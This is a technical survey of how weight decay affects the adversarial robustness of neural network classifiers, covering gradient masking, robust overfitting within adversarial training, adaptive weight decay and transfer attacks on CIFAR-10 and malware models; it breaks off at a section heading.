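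*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that ordinarily trained networks reached similar clean accuracy at different weight decay settings, and concludes that robustness is more sensitive to such settings. If so, someone tuning weight decay for clean accuracy may see almost no difference between two values that give noticeably different accuracy under attack.

### Early verdicts against weight decay

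The first papers on adversarial examples in neural networks did not recommend weight decay as a defence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports adversarial examples very close to the original for every network and every sample tested, and at least one of those networks was trained with weight decay. This shows that weight decay doesn't prevent adversarial examples, but not whether it makes them harder to find or increases the perturbation needed. The paper also compares the average distortion needed to reduce training accuracy to zero for linear classifiers trained on MNIST with different weight decay settings.

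Goodfellow and colleagues got more directly negative results with an l1 penalty on the first layer of a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but gave no regularisation benefit. In contrast, adversarial training of maxout networks worked well at a budget of 0.25.

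Their explanation was that the penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do. In a multiclass classifier, an l1 penalty accounts for the worst perturbation for each class's weights separately, although a single perturbation usually can't be the worst for all of them. They expected the overestimate to be larger in a deep network. The penalty also still applies when the network classifies an example with a comfortable margin, as it does in an SVM with the norm outside the hinge loss.

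This argument applies to a penalty large enough to cover the whole attack budget. A smaller penalty can still turn the boundary in a useful direction, as it did in the linear examples. Galloway and colleagues also objected that the maxout result came from a single trial, reported without the network's depth or the length of training. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an l1 penalty on one layer, whereas weight decay normally applies an l2 penalty to all layers.

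Galloway and colleagues suggest another reason why later researchers paid little attention to weight decay. Many did not regard adversarial examples as an overfitting problem, and some required that a defence not "seriously harm" clean accuracy. This requirement rules out strong weight decay before anyone has measured its benefits.

### How loose the bound from layer norms can be

The product of the layer norms, which some arguments for weight decay use as an upper bound on the effect of an attack, can be an extremely loose bound. In a network with ten wide hidden layers of equal width $m$, ReLUs, and random starting weights with variance $2/m$ (a common choice), each weight matrix has a norm of about $2\sqrt2$, or 2.8, so the product over the ten layers is about 33,000.

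As the gradient of one output score passes back to the input, multiplying by each layer's weights roughly doubles its squared length, and the ReLUs halve it by blocking about half of the units. The length therefore stays about the same from layer to layer. If the weights of the output layer have norm 1, the input gradient also has a norm of about 1. A very small l2 attack can then raise the score by about the attack's own l2 norm, whereas the bound allows an increase 33,000 times as large.

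The gap arises because the bound is calculated as if each layer received the input it amplifies most. Training will change both numbers and may narrow or widen the gap, but a fall in the bound is weak evidence that a network has become more robust.

### Weight decay before a normalisation layer

In a network with normalisation layers, the size of many weights has no effect on the output at all. Suppose a unit's incoming weights are $w$ and batch normalisation follows. Doubling $w$ doubles the unit's values, their mean and their standard deviation. Normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the factor of two cancels. (A small constant in the denominator makes the cancellation slightly inexact.)

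Weight decay still affects training, because it changes how far each step turns the weights. If doubling $w$ leaves the loss $L$ unchanged, it must halve the gradient with respect to $w$. The gradient is also perpendicular to $w$, since moving along $w$ changes nothing. Write $G$ for the size the gradient would have if $w$ had length 1. A step with learning rate η then turns $w$ by an angle of about

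$$\frac{\eta\,\|\nabla L(w)\|_2}{\|w\|_2}=\frac{\eta\,G}{\|w\|_2^2}.$$

Halving the weights therefore makes each step rotate them four times as far. The effective learning rate is $\eta/\|w\|_2^2$. Galloway and colleagues say that weight decay raises this rate, citing van Laarhoven's 2017 paper on l2 regularisation and normalisation.

The weights don't shrink to zero, because each perpendicular gradient step makes them slightly longer. In plain SGD, a step adds about $\eta^2G^2/\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared length, and weight decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. When the two balance, the angle per step is

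$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step turns the weights by about 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees. Quadrupling either the weight decay or the learning rate doubles the angle. For these layers, weight decay therefore acts more like a second learning rate than like the penalty in ridge regression.

Changing only the weight decay coefficient in such a network also changes the effective learning rate. If robustness improves, a higher learning rate might have produced the same improvement. This is one reason not to apply SVM results directly to modern networks.

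The cancellation doesn't apply to every layer. The output layer usually has no normalisation after it, so weight decay there still limits the size of the scores. Galloway and colleagues used batch normalisation in only one layer of their two-layer networks, which may be why weight decay still made such a large difference. They note that weight decay reduced the gap between training and test error even in networks with batch normalisation.

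### Flat minima and training stability

One proposal is that weight decay affects robustness through sharpness, which measures how strongly the training loss curves as the weights change. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Zimmer and Karame cite work by D'Angelo and colleagues that connects the product of learning rate and weight decay, $\eta\lambda$, to an implicit form of Jacobian regularisation, which keeps the network's derivatives small. They argue that lower sharpness accompanies lower curvature with respect to the input, so an attacker should need a larger perturbation.

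They tested the link between the two kinds of curvature by changing the learning rate, and their attack experiments concern attackers without access to the model. A white-box test of weight decay would still have to check that the link holds when the weight decay coefficient changes instead.

Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, directly measured how weight decay affects sharpness. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ tends to increase sharpness until it reaches about $2/\eta$, and in practice the sharpness then hovers near this limit. At a minimum with curvature $S$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta S$, so if $S$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than the last.

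Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in both fully connected and convolutional networks. In the convolutional networks it also damped the later oscillations. In a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.02$ and a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.02$, sharpness settled at about 80, whereas the usual formula, $2/\eta-\lambda$, predicts 99.98.

This shows that weight decay can make the training loss flatter with respect to the weights. That flatness does not measure robustness, because an attacker changes the input and leaves the weights alone. Flatness can also change while the classifier stays the same. For example, halving the weights before a normalisation layer quadruples the loss's curvature with respect to them but does not change the network's output for any input.

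### Large scores can hide vulnerability

Weak regularisation can also make a network look more robust than it is, through a form of gradient masking. Cross-entropy, like the logistic loss, keeps decreasing as scores grow on data that the model already fits perfectly, and weight decay limits this growth. When the scores are very large, the loss is almost flat around each correctly classified input, so an attack that follows the gradient of the loss may fail because the gradient is too small.

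With the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, 4), for example, the input stays at l2 distance 2 from the boundary however we scale the weights and constant, so a budget of 2.5 is enough for a successful attack. The attack in the table takes one step of length 2.5 along the gradient of the logistic loss, using 32-bit arithmetic.

| Weights | Score | Size of the gradient | Result of the attack |
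|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 1 | 0.13 | succeeds |
| (3, 4) | 10 | 0.0002 | succeeds |
| (30, 40) | 100 | 0 after rounding | input does not change |

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Once the score is above about 17, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack returns the original input. An experimenter who missed this would wrongly conclude that the model with the largest weights was the most robust of the three.

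Even without rounding, an attack that multiplies the gradient by a fixed number without rescaling it would fail on the second model. With a multiplier of 1, twenty steps would move the input by less than 0.005. In networks with more than two classes, rounding can also remove the correct class's part of the gradient before it removes the rest, so the attack moves in a poor direction.

Masking of this kind makes weakly regularised networks look more robust, since they tend to have larger scores, and so makes weight decay look less useful than it is. If large scores did interfere with the attack Galloway and colleagues used on enlarged MNIST images, a better attack would probably have lowered the accuracy of the networks without weight decay more than that of the others. Saturation is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit they found from weight decay.

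Demontis and colleagues largely avoided the problem. They attacked the classifier's score, which doesn't flatten the way the logistic loss does, and used a search to set the length of each step.

### Checking for gradient masking

A first precaution is to attack a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class, one such loss is

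$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. It becomes positive when the network misclassifies the input. With scores of 12 for the correct class and 2 and 1 for the others, the loss is −10/11. With scores of 120, 20 and 10 it is also −10/11, so enlarging the scores doesn't weaken the attack. With only two classes, one can use the score itself and steps of a fixed length.

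Another option is a minimum-distance attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect that distance, and the distance can also distinguish two networks that both have almost zero accuracy at the usual budgets. But an attack that relies on a saturated loss can still fail, in which case it overestimates the distance.

Raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero tests whether the attack works. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing on identical images. If a network still has high accuracy at that budget, the attack has failed. Galloway and colleagues attribute the zero-accuracy test to Athalye and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Galloway and colleagues raised the budget to 128/255, by which point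 every model's accuracy had fallen to chance.

An attack may pass this test by eventually reaching zero accuracy and still miss many adversarial inputs close to the original images. Comparing several attacks helps detect this problem. If a white-box attack does worse than a transfer attack or a single-step attack, it is probably missing adversarial inputs. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) applies such comparisons to a classifier that adds new categories as it learns. On all four data sets, iterative attacks were at least as strong as the fast gradient sign method, white-box attacks were at least as strong as transfer attacks, and accuracy fell smoothly as the budget grew. Adding steps strengthened the attack up to about 20 steps and had little effect beyond that.

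AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks by Croce and Hein, combines several methods for the same reason. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) lists them as two versions of the projected-gradient attack, FAB, and a query attack called Square. Square tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients from a flat loss don't affect it.

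The choice of attack can considerably change how robust a classifier appears. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) tests classifiers that take as input the weights of a small network representing an image, instead of the image's pixels. These classifiers appeared much more robust than ordinary ones under white-box attacks. AutoAttack reduced this advantage, and at the largest attack budget it lowered accuracy about as much as attacks usually do on ordinary classifiers. The paper attributes the difference to misleading gradients. It doesn't study weight decay, but a weight decay experiment that uses only one gradient attack could overestimate robustness for the same reason.

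### Modern image and language models

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no white-box tests of weight decay on modern image or language models. Researchers still study weight decay in large models, but they usually measure something other than adversarial robustness. Chen and colleagues, for example, varied the weight decay coefficient in language models with 338 million parameters and tested their own version of weight decay in models with up to 2 billion. They compared the models by validation loss and accuracy on standard benchmarks, and ran similar comparisons on the ImageNet photo dataset.

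The small-network results may not carry over to large models, which typically have normalisation in most layers and use AdamW, so their effective learning rate and form of weight decay differ from those in the MNIST experiments. Language models also take words or parts of words as inputs, and an attacker can't change a word by 0.03. A test would need another kind of limit, such as the number of words the attacker may replace, and the linear theory doesn't predict how weight decay would affect robustness to such replacements.

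## Weight decay within adversarial training

Adversarial training includes the attack in the training loss, so robustness no longer depends on the side effects of small weights. Weight decay still matters, probably because it limits how much the network memorises the attacked training images. Most measurements come from work between 2020 and 2022 on CIFAR-10 and similar image datasets.

### The min-max objective

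Ghiasi and colleagues write adversarial training with a weight penalty as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the perturbations. Averaged over the training set, the objective is

$$\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 .$$

For linear regression the inner maximum has a closed form, but for a network each training step has to approximate it with an attack. On CIFAR-10 a common choice is ten projected-gradient steps of 2/255 from a random start, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The optimiser then updates the weights once on the attacked images, as it would on ordinary training data. Each update takes about eleven backward passes instead of one.

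A linear classifier shows what the penalty adds. As in the robust hinge loss, an l2 attacker subtracts ε from every distance, so the logistic loss becomes

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_2\,(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon)}\big).$$

According to Galloway and colleagues, adversarial training translates the data relative to the loss, while weight decay still scales the data, as in ordinary training.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and two training points are on the correct side of the decision boundary, at distances 0.3 and 0.1. The attack moves them to 0.1 and −0.1. The loss is then 1.6 times as steep at the second point as at the first if the weight norm is 5, and 148 times as steep if the norm is 50. A weak penalty therefore lets training concentrate on the points that the attacker can still flip. Some of those may be mislabelled or unusual images, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

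### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, researchers can often train a network until it fits the training set almost perfectly without increasing the test error. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the error on attacked training images kept falling, a pattern known as robust overfitting.

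The same thing happened on every data set tested. The table compares the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) that had the lowest robust test error with the network at the end of training.

| Data | Budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | l-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
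| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

In the first four rows, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so an experimenter who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the rise in robust error. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published model and are much noisier.

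Adversarially trained networks can be much more robust on training images than on test images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. It withstood attacks on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. In ordinary training the corresponding gap was always below ten points.

Robust overfitting is more severe when training uses larger perturbation budgets. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds the effect much less pronounced at 2/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images for which a network withstood attacks at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The overfitted network had kept the features it needed to classify clean images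 but had also memorised noise, which distorted the decision boundary and brought it closer to these images. This resembles the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin produced by overfitting linear SVMs.

Shrinking the networks doesn't help. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their WideResNet, its best robust error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Training for longer and adding units both let a network fit its training data more closely, but only longer training made it less robust here.

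### Stronger penalties compared with early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint that classified the attacked images most accurately. An 18-layer ResNet chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9% on CIFAR-10.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of published defences. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on an image and on its attacked version, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

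Rice and colleagues then tested whether l1 or l2 penalties could replace early stopping. For l2 they tried coefficients from 0.0005 to 5, mostly in factors of ten. Large coefficients eliminated robust overfitting, with the training and test curves coinciding, but the networks fitted both sets poorly. At the end of training, the best l1 penalty left a robust error of 53.0%. For the best l2 penalty, they report two different final errors, 55.2% and 51.4%, and two different coefficients, 0.05 and 0.005. Both l2 errors are well above the 46.9% from early stopping.

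Combining the l2 penalty with the best checkpoint gave a robust error of 46.4%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint without the extra penalty. A difference of 0.3 points on 10,000 test images could easily be noise. Clean error was 14.9% with the extra penalty and 18.2% without it, so the stronger penalty may have improved clean accuracy more than robustness.

The early-stopped network in this experiment had already been trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, so the experiment tests whether a stronger penalty adds anything and has no results for weaker ones. It therefore does not show that weight decay is useless in adversarial training.

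More data was the only addition that clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best robust error fell to 40.2%.

### How much a small change matters

Pang, Yang and colleagues tested the weaker settings in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They first listed the settings of 21 earlier methods, of which four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Few readers would have considered these differences when comparing the methods' results.

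They then trained two WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at each of the three values, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and kept everything else fixed. The table gives accuracy at the checkpoint that did best against a ten-step attack.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean | Ten-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 layers, width 10 | 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 34 layers, width 10 | 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
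| 34 layers, width 10 | 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| 34 layers, width 20 | 0.0001 | 86.2% | 49.7% | 47.6% |
| 34 layers, width 20 | 0.0002 | 86.7% | 51.4% | 49.0% |
| 34 layers, width 20 | 0.0005 | 87.0% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added about 6 points of accuracy under AutoAttack without reducing clean accuracy. The gain was 7 to 8 points under the weaker ten-step attack, so using that attack alone would have somewhat overstated the improvement.

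Each figure comes from the best checkpoint, so early stopping can't make up for weak weight decay. Pang and colleagues found that networks with smaller coefficients learned faster at first but overfit sooner. Cutting the learning rate before overfitting began didn't close the gap. The network with a coefficient of 0.0005 also had wider margins in cross-sections of the input space.

These results are consistent with those of Rice and colleagues, whose grid started at 0.0005. Robustness improves as weight decay increases to roughly that value and gains little from much larger coefficients. Ghiasi and colleagues' best fixed value, 0.00089, is similar.

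The size of the effect depends on the training method. On the narrower network, raising the coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 3.5 points for plain adversarial training and by 2 to 3 points for TRADES, but by only 1.1 points for FastAT and 1.4 for FreeAT, two faster methods. The best value can also depend on the architecture. With several activation functions that return negative values, a coefficient of 0.0005 made the networks much worse, and Pang and colleagues had to use 0.00005.

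Their comparison of optimisers may contain a hidden difference in weight decay. An 18-layer ResNet trained by SGD with momentum had an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.5%, and one trained by AdamW had 42.4%. The initial learning rate was 0.1 for SGD and 0.0001 for AdamW. If both used the default coefficient of 0.0005, and the software multiplied it by the learning rate as PyTorch does, weight decay shrank the weights at most a thousandth as much per step under AdamW as under SGD.

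It is also unclear why the larger coefficient helps. These networks use batch normalisation, so a larger coefficient raises their effective learning rate. By the formula for plain SGD, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 more than doubles the angle by which each step turns the weights. Pang and colleagues didn't adjust the learning rate to compensate, so larger steps could explain part of the gain.

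### Adaptive weight decay

The influence of a fixed weight decay coefficient changes during training because the size of the loss gradient changes. Ghiasi and colleagues saw this cause problems in a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Robust validation accuracy fell late in training with small coefficients, and although large ones prevented the fall, the network then fitted the training data badly. Even the best fixed value, 0.00089, left some robust overfitting.

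Their remedy fixes the ratio between the two parts of the update instead of the coefficient. The penalty contributes $\lambda w$ to the gradient and the loss contributes $\nabla L$. The experimenter chooses a target $r$ for $\|\lambda w\|/\|\nabla L\|$, and each training step then works as follows:

1. Attack the batch and compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights.
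2. Set $\lambda_t = r\,\|\nabla L\|/\|w\|$, which gives the penalty exactly the chosen share.
3. Smooth the coefficient by taking 0.9 of the new value and 0.1 of the previous average.
4. Update the weights with the smoothed coefficient, $w \leftarrow w-\eta(\nabla L+\bar\lambda_t w)$.

With $r=0.022$, a weight norm of 10 and a gradient norm of 0.5, step 2 gives a coefficient of 0.0011. If the gradient norm rises to 2, the coefficient rises to 0.0044, or about 0.0041 after smoothing. The optimiser treats the coefficient as a constant when it updates the weights, so the method needs no second derivatives and adds almost no computing time.

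The penalty therefore becomes stronger when the loss gradient is large and weaker when it is small. Ghiasi and colleagues argue that this keeps the network from fitting noisy examples late in training. In a separate test, they flipped 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100. The network trained with the adaptive method was then 4 points more accurate than the other network, although both had reached about 70% accuracy on clean labels.

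For the robustness tests, they tuned both methods and tried up to twice as many fixed coefficients as values of $r$. They trained with a seven-step attack, used early stopping, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Data | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 87.1% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
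| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 61.4% | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.9% | 48.5% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| SVHN | 92.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 84.0% | 85.4% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 91.0% | 90.4% | 32.4% | 39.2% |

Robust accuracy rose on all six data sets, by 0.5 to 7 points, and clean accuracy rose on five. Weight norms fell sharply, from 35.6 to 7.1 on CIFAR-10, although the drop means little by itself in networks with normalisation layers.

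The size of the gain calls for caution, because both the fixed-decay network (45.2% on CIFAR-10) and the adaptive one (50.0%) scored below the 52.2% that Pang and colleagues reached with a fixed decay of 0.0005. The two groups used different depths, learning-rate schedules and training attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that other settings matter as much as the adaptive rule.

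Retuning the fixed weight decay coefficient also narrows the gap with adaptive decay. On CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues switched to ASAM, an optimiser designed to find flat minima. A fixed coefficient of 0.0005 gave 22.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 29.5% for adaptive decay. Raising the fixed coefficient to 0.00281 increased accuracy to 26.4%, closing more than half of the gap.

The adaptive rule also changes the effective learning rate. When growth and shrinkage balance, as in the previous section, weights before a normalisation layer turn by about $2r$ per step under plain SGD, whatever the learning rate. With fixed decay, they turn less as the learning rate falls. This difference may explain why Ghiasi and colleagues find their method less sensitive to the learning rate. It also makes the improvement harder to attribute to the smaller weights.

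### Perturbing the weights instead of shrinking them

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains the network to tolerate changes to its weights without penalising their size. After attacking a batch of images, it searches for a small change $v$ to the weights that raises the loss on them. It computes the gradient at $w+v$ and applies the resulting step to the original $w$. In each layer, the norm of $v$ is limited to a fraction γ of the norm of the weights. If γ is 0.005 and a layer's weights have norm 10, the change to that layer can have a norm of at most 0.05.

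A relative limit on weight perturbations avoids one weakness of weight decay. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the l2 penalty but not the network's outputs. Under a relative limit, the permitted perturbations scale with the weights, so this rescaling doesn't change their effect on the outputs.

Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet and a 20-step attack. Weight perturbation raised the best robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.8% to 55.4%. Adding the l1 or l2 penalties that Rice and colleagues had tuned gave no improvement over early stopping. Searching for $v$ increased training time by about 8%.

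The gain remains under AutoAttack, but it is smaller for plain adversarial training than for TRADES. On a 34-layer WideResNet, plain adversarial training's robust accuracy rose from 52.6% to 54.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.6%. With TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.2%. These networks also used weight decay, usually at 0.0005, so the perturbation supplements the penalty.

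Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit to a flatter training loss, meaning one that changes less when the weights change. Flatter losses went with smaller gaps between robust training and test accuracy. But flatness alone doesn't ensure high robust accuracy. Early stopping gave the flattest loss of the methods they compared but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network hadn't finished learning. Setting γ to 0.02 made the loss flatter than smaller values did but lowered robust accuracy.

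### Penalising the input gradient

A third approach, similar to the one Yadav and colleagues used for kernel classifiers, penalises the input gradient. It replaces the inner maximum with the first-order estimate from earlier:

$$\ell(x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y)\|_q .$$

With the logistic loss, this penalty falls mainly on misclassified points, even for a linear classifier. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4), the l2 norm of the input gradient is about 3.7 at a point with a score of −1 and 0.0002 at the point with a score of 10.

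A network can also lower this penalty through gradient masking, by increasing its scores on images it already classifies correctly. Weight decay can partly offset this weakness.

Wu and colleagues describe training with input-gradient penalties as fast but only comparable to adversarial training in robustness. They base this on earlier papers and didn't test such a penalty themselves.

### The strongest models of 2025 and 2026

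Recent leaderboards contain few new models. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at the usual budget of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. In April 2026, a WideResNet from 2023 still led RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, with a robust accuracy of 42.7%. Its training set included 50 million synthetic images.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives the most recent detailed recipe found in a search. It combines TRADES, synthetic images, averaged weights and SGD with a weight decay of 0.0005, the value Rice and colleagues used in 2020. The search found no recipe from 2025 or 2026 that gives a top-ranked model's weight decay, and no experiment that isolates the effect of weight decay in such a model.

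The closest recent test is of fast adversarial training, which saves computation by using a one-step attack. This method can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist that attack but suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones, even on training images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) includes an l2 penalty among its comparisons. In results averaged over three runs, the networks with the penalty still lost their robustness late in training.

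The older results on weight decay may not apply to models trained on synthetic data. In the 2024 scaling experiments, the network trained on each synthetic image only once, so it had little chance to memorise any of them. If weight decay helps mainly by limiting memorisation, it should matter less there, but if it helps through the effective learning rate, it could matter as much as before.

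## Attackers who cannot see the model

An attacker without access to a model's weights can use a transfer attack or a query attack. Weight decay seems to affect the two differently. In recent experiments on CIFAR-10, weaker weight decay made networks harder to fool with transfer attacks, while moderately strong weight decay made some networks harder to fool with query attacks. The transfer result conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' advice that defenders use strongly regularised models.

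### Gradient size and alignment

In an l2 transfer attack, the attacker computes the input gradient $\hat h$ of the surrogate and moves the input a distance ε in that direction. The target has its own gradient $h$ at the same input. For a small perturbation, the target's loss therefore rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h}{\|\hat h\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|h\|_2\cos\varphi ,$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis and colleagues derive this formula and call the cosine the gradient alignment. A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so the cosine is 1. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.25 achieves a quarter of the white-box increase. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

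Regularising the target can shrink $\|h\|_2$ and also raise the cosine. Suppose two classes differ only in their first feature, and a typical input from the positive class is (1, 0, 0). Two weakly regularised linear models are trained on different samples, and each also puts weight on a feature that happened to separate its own training data. The target has weights (1, 3, 0) and the surrogate has weights (1, 0, 3). A stronger penalty would change these to (0.8, 0.3, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.3). The last column gives the l2 budget needed to move the typical input to the target's boundary.

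| Target's penalty | Attack computed on | Target's gradient size | Cosine | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the target itself | 3.16 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Strong | the target itself | 0.85 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Weak | weakly regularised surrogate | 3.16 | 0.10 | 3.16 |
| Strong | weakly regularised surrogate | 0.85 | 0.30 | 3.16 |
| Weak | strongly regularised surrogate | 3.16 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Strong | strongly regularised surrogate | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.07 |

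The stronger penalty triples the perturbation budget a white-box attacker needs but doesn't change the budget a transfer attacker needs, because it removes weight from a feature that the surrogate doesn't use. Regularising the surrogate cuts the transfer attacker's required budget to a third.

This example assumes the two models have different weaknesses. If both had learnt the same fragile feature, as they would with unlimited data in the earlier two-feature example, regularising the target would also help against transferred attacks.

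### Which surrogates produce the best attacks

Demontis and colleagues tested transfer with the digit and Android malware classifiers from their white-box experiments. For the digits, they trained the surrogates on 5,900 images that the targets had never seen, and did not query the targets. They then ran each surrogate's attacks against every target.

On average, attacks transferred better from strongly regularised surrogates, most clearly at an l2 budget of 2. Attacks from surrogates trained on only 20% of the surrogate data, or 1,180 images, caused similar error rates. An attacker may therefore need only a small amount of similar data and no knowledge of the target's learning algorithm.

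They compared the strong and weak surrogates of each algorithm over ten repetitions. On the digits, at a budget of 1, the strong surrogate did better every time. On the malware data, with 30 added features, it did better in nine of the ten repetitions for logistic regression and neural networks, and in all ten for the other algorithms.

Their explanation is that strongly regularised surrogates depend less on the particular sample they were trained on. They trained surrogates on ten different training sets and measured how much the loss at a given input varied. Attacks transferred worse from surrogates whose loss varied more. The loss of a weakly regularised surrogate tends to have local peaks close to the original input, and a gradient search can stop at one of these even if the target has no peak there. Attacks on strongly regularised surrogates need larger perturbations but are more likely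 to fool other models.

Averaging the gradients of several surrogates has a similar effect. If the attacker in the example above averages ten weakly regularised surrogates, each with its stray weight on a different feature, the budget needed falls from 3.16 to 1.38. Demontis and colleagues point out that training one strongly regularised surrogate takes less computation.

Transfer attacks also work against models that have no input gradient. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to fool on the digits. One tree checked whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much harder to fool on the malware data, where the attacker could change only a few features.

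These results are mainly useful to attackers. The significance tests for transfer compare surrogates and don't test whether a strongly regularised *target* is safer. The advice to defenders relies on the white-box tests and on the gradient size in the formula. But a smaller gradient only lowers the maximum effect of a transfer attack, and the actual effect can stay the same or rise if the surrogate's and target's gradients become more closely aligned.

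### Deep networks as surrogates

Strong weight decay doesn't seem to make larger networks better surrogates. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained CIFAR-10 surrogates with seven weight decay coefficients from 0.000005 to 0.005. Attacks from 50- and 101-layer surrogates transferred best when the surrogate's weight decay equalled the targets', while attacks from an 18-layer surrogate transferred best with weaker weight decay. Gubri and colleagues suggest that light regularisation lets a small network imitate larger targets more closely.

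Another form of regularisation, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), did help the attack. SAM trains a network to keep a low loss when its weights change slightly. With an unusually large permitted change to the weights, SAM raised the attack's success rate against a 50-layer ResNet from 81% to 97% at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Against VGG19, which has a quite different design, the success rate rose from 26% to 61%.

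*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a trade-off between how smooth a surrogate is and how well its gradients match the target's. It finds that penalising input gradients is particularly good for smoothness, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) for gradient similarity. So whether attacks from a regularised surrogate transfer better depends on the kind of regularisation as well as its strength.

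### Weight decay in the target

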